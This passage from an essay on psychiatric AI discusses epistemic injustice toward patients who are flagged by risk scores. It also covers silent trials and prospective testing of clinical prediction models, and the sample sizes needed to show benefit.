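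In *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) answered that a handful of cases cannot show how psychiatrists usually behave. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them and generally believe it. When they doubt a claim, they interview the patient again, phone relatives and read old records, so they will probably discover a mistake in time. A diagnosis can also be relevant to a person's reliability in a way that race and gender are not. And a clinician who dismisses a patient unfairly already violates ordinary standards of good practice. Kious and colleagues feared that talk of injustice would make psychiatrists feel they had to act as though they believed everything patients told them.

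In *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care* (2023), Aftab replied that no prominent theorist asks for that. Clinicians should give each statement the credence it merits, and should not raise or lower their usual standards because the speaker is a psychiatric patient. In their rejoinder, *What does epistemic injustice add?* (2023), Kious and colleagues agreed that dismissing a patient's physical complaint because of a psychiatric diagnosis would be unjust, but maintained that "bad clinical reasoning" already described this adequately. Aftab objected in a later essay, *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, that good clinical practice is not fixed or well defined.

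AI strengthens Aftab's objection. The safeguards that Kious and colleagues describe take time, and in the emergency case the patient is sent away before anyone phones a relative. Standards of practice can also change. If most doctors come to follow the opioid score, a doctor who refuses opioids to the surgical patient will be meeting the standard, and an appeal to good practice will no longer protect the patient.

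Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) point out in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that, in Fricker's original definition, testimonial injustice occurs only if the hearer's prejudice about the speaker's social identity causes the loss of credibility, so an innocent error does not count. By this test, none of McCradden's cases clearly qualifies as written. The surgeon's patient loses credibility because of a score, and the psychiatrist in the third case may simply be afraid of a suicide. The emergency case comes closest, because a stigmatised diagnosis leads to the low score, but the staff themselves may hold no prejudice about it.

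Radoilska and Foreman (2023) give a broader definition that fits better. In *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry*, they define the wrong as discounting relevant evidence without good reason, and say that people typically do this unintentionally. The first two cases meet that description. In the third, the psychiatrist at least asked, and whether she had good reason to disregard the answer depends on how much she should have trusted the alert.

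The choice of definition matters more for claims about how common the problem is than for the patient. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured the extent of epistemic injustice in healthcare, and no accepted way of measuring it. Slack and Barclay, however, cite research in which clinicians gave more weight to information from prescription monitoring programmes than to patients' testimony.

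*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) also offers a little evidence that people fear being disbelieved. The researchers questioned 20 people in the UK about medical AI, and 17 of them placed themselves in a minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously hopeful, but the researchers list epistemic injustice among the participants' concerns. That label is probably the researchers' own, because they drew their themes heavily from existing literature, and a study of this size cannot show how widespread the worry is.

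### When a patient denies a real risk

Kious and colleagues describe a depressed and suicidal man in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of paracetamol, and marks around his neck suggest a hanging. Kious and colleagues would doubt him and look for more evidence, and they suspect many advocates of epistemic justice would call this wrong. On Aftab's account, doubting him is not wrong, because the physical evidence is a good reason to do so.

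The case is harder when the only evidence against the patient's account is a prediction. Slack and Barclay discuss digital phenotyping, the continuous analysis of data from phones and wearable devices for signs of illness. In one study, unusual patterns in such data predicted relapse in schizophrenia with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%. If one patient in ten were about to relapse, about seven in ten alerts would be false. The system might mistake a phone left on a table for a person lying in bed, or the weeks after a broken leg for social withdrawal. The patient is usually best placed to correct such mistakes, yet clinicians may treat her disagreement as a lack of insight, and so as another symptom.

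A patient's denial is evidence even after an app has flagged them as suicidal. Suppose an app monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are suicidal, and flags 16 of the 20 along with 49 of the others. A flagged patient then has a 25% chance of being suicidal. A psychiatrist asks all 65 flagged patients whether they are suicidal. Of the 16 who are, 8 deny it, as do 48 of the 49 who aren't. A flagged patient who denies being suicidal therefore has a 14% chance of being suicidal (8 out of 56).

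The denial lowers the risk by almost half, though it does not prove that the patient is safe. The figure would be 4% if only two of the 16 hid their intentions, and 23%, barely below the original 25%, if 14 did. So a clinician needs to know how often people in danger deny it, which she cannot get from a score. She cannot reasonably count both answers as bad signs. The 25% is an average of the risk among those who say yes and those who say no, so if one answer raises the risk, the other must lower it.

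The same arithmetic supports what Kious and colleagues say about the man in the emergency room. Suppose 94 of every 100 patients with his physical signs have attempted suicide and half of those 94 deny it, while the other six truthfully deny it. Of the 53 patients who deny an attempt, 47 have made one, so the probability of an attempt after a denial is still 89%.

Slack and Barclay grant that digital tools will sometimes be right when the patient is wrong, and that the data could also support a patient who says her medication is not working. They do not try to settle whose view should prevail in general, but they propose that a result should at most start a conversation and should never by itself justify detention or forced treatment. Under this rule, the psychiatrist in the third case was right to call the patient in. She then needed something besides the alert, such as a recent attempt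 or a worried relative, before applying for a mandatory evaluation.

Under this rule, some people whom an app correctly flags will convincingly deny their intentions, show no other signs, and go home. The alternative looks worse with current suicide models because most of their flags are false alarms. A much more accurate model would make the rule harder to defend, although a clinician could still offer help that the patient is free to refuse.

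## What evidence would show benefit, and what trials have found

Psychiatrists can be given a risk score long before anyone knows whether seeing it helps their patients. McCradden and colleagues would test this with prospective trials in the relevant patients, as medicine does for psychiatric drugs. A prospective trial enrols patients and then records what happens to them, whereas most studies of predictive accuracy use existing records.

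McCradden and colleagues apply the same standard to informed consent. They think the clinician should know under what conditions researchers tested the model on patients, tell the patient about that evaluation, and explain how the prediction affected the recommendation. In the opioid case, the doctor would have to say whether anyone had tested the score on people who had taken opioids safely for years, and whether such patients fared better when doctors used it. If nobody had tested it on them, the patient would learn more from hearing that than from a list of the factors behind her score, which is the kind of explanation some writers think consent requires.

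This requires many clinicians to do more than they do now. McCradden and colleagues note that many patients seldom hear the reasons for their existing treatment. There also has to be an evaluation for clinicians to describe.

### Three stages of testing

In *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out three stages for gathering evidence of benefit: exploratory work on existing data, a silent trial, and a prospective clinical evaluation.

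In the first stage, researchers build a model from old records and check whether it predicts well enough to be worth testing. No patient's care changes, so the main ethical questions are who may use the records and for what, which the framework handles through data governance. In the United States, studies that use only de-identified records are exempt from review by an ethics board, according to Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady in *Institutional Review Board Approval*.

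In a silent trial, researchers run the model on current patients without showing its outputs to the people treating them. The risk to patients is small. Under US rules, an institutional review board can waive consent for a study of identifiable records if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

In the third stage, clinicians see the predictions and may act on them. American rules require informed consent for research that carries more than minimal risk. The moral basis for a clinical trial at this stage is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about whether patients would do better with or without the tool. The trial is justified only if the model has passed its silent trial, and passing does not settle whether the tool benefits patients.

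McCradden and colleagues allow many study designs within these stages, from observational studies to controlled trials. That makes the framework practical, but an observational study at the third stage would be weaker evidence than that used to justify most drugs. If patients do better after a clinic adopts a model, the cause could be a new team or patients who were less ill to begin with.

Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, welcomed the second and third stages but objected to the first. They wrote that only publicly funded research has to go through ethics review, while most development of these models is privately funded. The data governance that the framework relies on was also not yet standard practice. In addition, American ethics boards are not allowed to consider the long-range effects of the knowledge a study produces, even if insurers could later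 use a model that predicts adverse health events to refuse people cover.

Their own remedy was a review at Stanford University that required researchers to describe their project's risks to society, and how they would reduce them, before they could receive grants from an AI institute. The review applies only to people seeking those grants, so a private company could still avoid it.

A hospital can also skip the stages by calling a new tool "quality improvement", which in Canada does not need a research ethics board's approval. *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), an ethics guide from Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, rejects this for most medical AI. It reserves the label for changes whose risks and benefits are already known, and cites McCradden's work for the claim that the risks and benefits of most AI systems are not. SickKids, her former hospital, already treats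 AI tools as research.

### What a silent trial can show

One of the clearest examples comes from SickKids. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which McCradden co-wrote, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of babies with a swollen kidney. The model predicts which babies have an obstruction that will need surgery, so that the others might avoid painful tests. On images held back from the original dataset, it had an AUC of 0.90.

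The team then ran the model silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidneys from 150 patients. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had more obstructions on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so studying the original data more carefully could not have revealed the problem. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets and tested it silently on a third set, of 711 kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91.

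They also checked the model for bias. It detected at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup they could test, including all in girls. But the third dataset contained only six obstructed kidneys in girls. A model that missed a quarter of such kidneys would still detect all six about 18% of the time. A silent trial can reveal unfairness only if each group includes enough patients with the outcome, which will be hard to achieve for suicide or a first episode of psychosis.

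Silent trials of other models have also shown the need to measure performance on live data. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models that researchers ran silently at Stanford to predict laboratory results. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, adds that the silent stage measures missing data, delays and how often a model would raise an alert. Alert frequency matters in psychiatry because most suicide alerts are false and each one takes a clinician's time.

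Besides estimating how many patients a model correctly flags, a silent trial could show how many of them already receive extra care, a question Kwong and colleagues did not focus on. Because clinicians do not see the model's output, researchers can compare its flags with what clinicians did unprompted. If clinicians had already arranged extra care for most of the correctly flagged patients, the model has little to add. A silent trial cannot estimate how many clinicians would act on a flag, or how many events the treatment would then prevent.

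A silent trial is ethically harder to run for suicide risk than for kidney disease, because a researcher who sees the scores may learn that a patient appears to be in danger while the patient's psychiatrist does not know. One solution is for nobody to look at individual scores until follow-up ends. Another is to set a very high threshold above which the team tells the psychiatrist, although the trial then no longer shows what would have happened to those patients without the model.

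Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) grew out of this kind of work. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) presented it as a collaboration on testing AI in the place where a hospital intends to use it. According to the University of Adelaide, the project checks whether a tool works locally and whether it meets its users' needs.

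Hospitals do not yet agree on how to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, whose corresponding author is Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide, considered 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75, according to a company's summary, OwnYourAI's *A Scoping Review of Silent Trials for Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Many studies reported the AUC but often neglected how people would use the tool and what patients and staff thought of it. Methods and measures varied greatly, and there was little clear guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). For now, a statement that a model has "passed a silent trial" means little without details of how the trial was run.

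### Testing the model together with the clinic

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, argue that a trial should not treat the model as the whole treatment. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients. They borrow the term "intervention ensemble" from earlier work on drug trials, where it means the drug together with these conditions, and apply it to AI. They consider interpretability desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for using a model responsibly. One of them, Alex John London, had previously defended accurate models that nobody can interpret.

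The ensemble has six elements. Applied to the pregnancy model that Costa and colleagues built, they would raise questions like these:

| Element | Question for the pregnancy model |
|---|---|
| Use case | How is a depression score in early pregnancy supposed to help a woman? |
| Task and outcome | What does the model predict, and what does the midwife do with the score? |
| Performance threshold | How well must it do, compared with a midwife's judgement or a questionnaire? |
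| Performance across groups | Does it work as well for women in each country and age group? |
| Use parameters and limitations | At what stage of pregnancy does it work, and for whom should nobody use it? |
| Monitoring | Who checks that it still works after the clinic's patients or records change? |

The main example in the paper is IDx-DR, an approved system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. In a trial at ten primary care sites, where staff with four hours' training operated it, the system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. McCradden and colleagues praise the clear account of the camera, the staff and the patients, but point out that nobody had directly tested whether patients saw a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight.

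Whether an AI system benefits patients can depend as much on the staff around it as on the software. The paper cites research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital system for detecting sepsis, which worked largely because nurses pressed medical teams to respond to its warnings. Another hospital could use the same model without nurses in that role and see no benefit. In psychiatry, the person who phones a flagged patient might play a similar role.

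A good result from testing the whole ensemble does not show which part was responsible. If suicide attempts fall after a clinic introduces a suicide model along with follow-up calls, the calls might have worked just as well for patients chosen some other way. In the earlier screening example, treating the same number of patients at random would have prevented about 10 of the 80 events, so using the model prevented about 70 more. To measure the model's contribution, a trial would need a third group in which clinicians offered the same number of calls without seeing any scores.

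### What tests in psychiatry have found

Two large reviews looked for this kind of evidence in psychiatry and found almost none. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry* (Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues, 2020) searched the literature up to July 2019 and identified 584 studies that had developed a prediction model, 27 of which had also tested it on external data. Only one study concerned putting a model into practice, and it was a protocol for research that had not yet been done.

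Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, examined 308 models from a literature search up to September 2020. They judged 94.5% of them to be at high risk of bias, usually because of how the researchers analysed the data. Among models with enough information to tell, the typical one had about four patients with the outcome for every predictor its developers considered. A common rule is to have at least ten, and newer advice is to have 20. With too few patients, a model learns chance patterns in its sample. Of the 49 models with an AUC from both the original and an external sample, 38 did worse in the external one.

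Two of the 308 models, both for psychosis risk, had been assessed with decision curve analysis, which estimates benefit from predictions and known outcomes. One of them also became a risk calculator, and studies of it in practice gave early evidence that it was technically feasible and that clinicians would use it. This is an advance on accuracy alone, but it does not show that patients became less ill. Meehan and colleagues found virtually no published evaluation of whether using any of the models improved patients' outcomes.

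Both searches ended before 2021, so these counts leave out later trials, including trials of tools that help doctors choose an antidepressant. The counts show how the field developed but cannot establish whether a particular current tool works. Spittal and colleagues' 2025 review suggests that the underlying studies are still weak, at least those on suicide.

McCradden and colleagues cite a 2021 randomised psychotherapy trial by Constantino and others, which found that patients benefited from being matched to particular therapists rather than assigned as usual. McCradden and colleagues warn that a list of the features behind a match would not show which of them produced the benefit. But the trial also supports their comparison with drugs, because a clinic could reasonably adopt the matching without knowing exactly why it works.

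There are many more trials of AI elsewhere in medicine. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. An earlier review, which the normative framework cites, found that about two-fifths of the AI tools tested in trials did no better than standard care. Most of the 86 trials involved medical images, particularly in gastroenterology and radiology. The 81% is a poor guide to what psychiatric trials will find, because a psychiatrist who receives a suicide alert has no next step as obvious as removing a missed growth that software points out during a colonoscopy.

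Therapy chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because the software is itself the treatment. Researchers can assign people to use it or not and measure their symptoms, with no clinician's decision in between. In 2022 McCradden and colleagues described chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy as being in their infancy and slow to gain users. The choice of comparison also matters, since a chatbot that outperforms a waiting list may be no better than a self-help book and much worse than a therapist. A chatbot's success would not show that a risk score helps anyone.

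### How large a trial has to be

Part of the reason for the shortage of trials is arithmetic. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ is the share of patients with the outcome under ordinary care and p₂ is the share with the tool, they need roughly

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

By this calculation, a trial of a tool that raises the share of depressed patients who improve from 50% to 60% would need 385 patients per group, which is manageable. The suicide-attempt model in the screening example is far harder to test, because even in the best case it lowered the rate only from 0.5% to 0.42%. The table also covers the less favourable case, in which the model prevented 16 events instead of 80.

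| What the trial tests | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant tool (patients who improve) | 50% | 60% | 385 |
| Suicide-attempt model, best case | 0.5% | 0.42% | About 112,000 |
| Suicide-attempt model, 16 events prevented | 0.5% | 0.484% | About 3 million |
| Best case, flagged patients only | 3.9% | 3.1% | About 8,800 |

The last row describes a design that requires less follow-up. Researchers run the model on everyone, then randomly decide for each flagged patient whether the clinician sees the flag. Patients without a flag would get the same care either way, so leaving them out loses no information about whether showing flags helps. Software can screen the roughly 170,000 people the trial still needs, and researchers need to follow only about 17,600 of them. Hiding half the flags is acceptable only while nobody knows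 whether showing them helps, and the patients whose flags stay hidden must get all their usual care.

Researchers may choose to measure a more common outcome, such as how often clinicians ask about suicide after an alert, because the trial can be small and quick. Such a trial can show that the alert changed what clinicians did. That change is necessary for benefit but doesn't prove it, since many of the extra conversations will be with people who were never in danger.

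### Models that change faster than trials

*Clinical deployment environments* objects to comparing models with drugs because a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while a developer may update a model several times before a trial of the first version ends. It also argues that a model useful in one hospital may not work in the next, so a single large trial cannot permanently establish that it works. Of roughly 350,000 studies on the American trials register in 2020, 358 evaluated machine learning in health, and only 66 of those were randomised. None of the 66 used data from electronic health records, the main source for many psychiatric models.

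The paper still recommends randomisation because it deals with unanticipated biases. It proposes reserving full drug-style trials for models that propose a new biological treatment, and having hospitals test other models quickly and continuously. The flagged-patient design suits continuous testing well, since a hospital's software could keep randomising a small share of flags after each update.

Island Health's guide describes Health Canada's "predetermined change control plan", in which a developer states in advance what it expects to change in a model, how it will make the changes and what effect they will have. The plan may not change the device's medical purpose. A developer could use such a plan to retrain a model that predicts relapse on newer records, but not to turn it into one that decides who should go to hospital.

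A silent trial, part of McCradden's framework, can check a new version of a model faster than a new clinical trial could. The first silent run of the kidney model took five months. If the new version flags nearly the same patients as the old one and the clinic responds in the same way, the earlier trial's results probably still apply. That is less safe to assume if it flags different patients, even if its AUC is higher. The treatment may not work as well for those patients, and a silent trial cannot measure whether it does.

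Some changes come from the clinic, as when staff leave, follow-up calls stop, or doctors begin to ignore the alerts. McCradden and colleagues therefore ask hospitals to monitor the whole ensemble and revise it as conditions change. Monitoring needs to include patients' outcomes, because van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC can rise while patients get worse. A hospital can hide a few randomly chosen flags and compare those patients' outcomes with those of patients whose flags are shown, although for rare outcomes it may need to pool its results with other hospitals for years.
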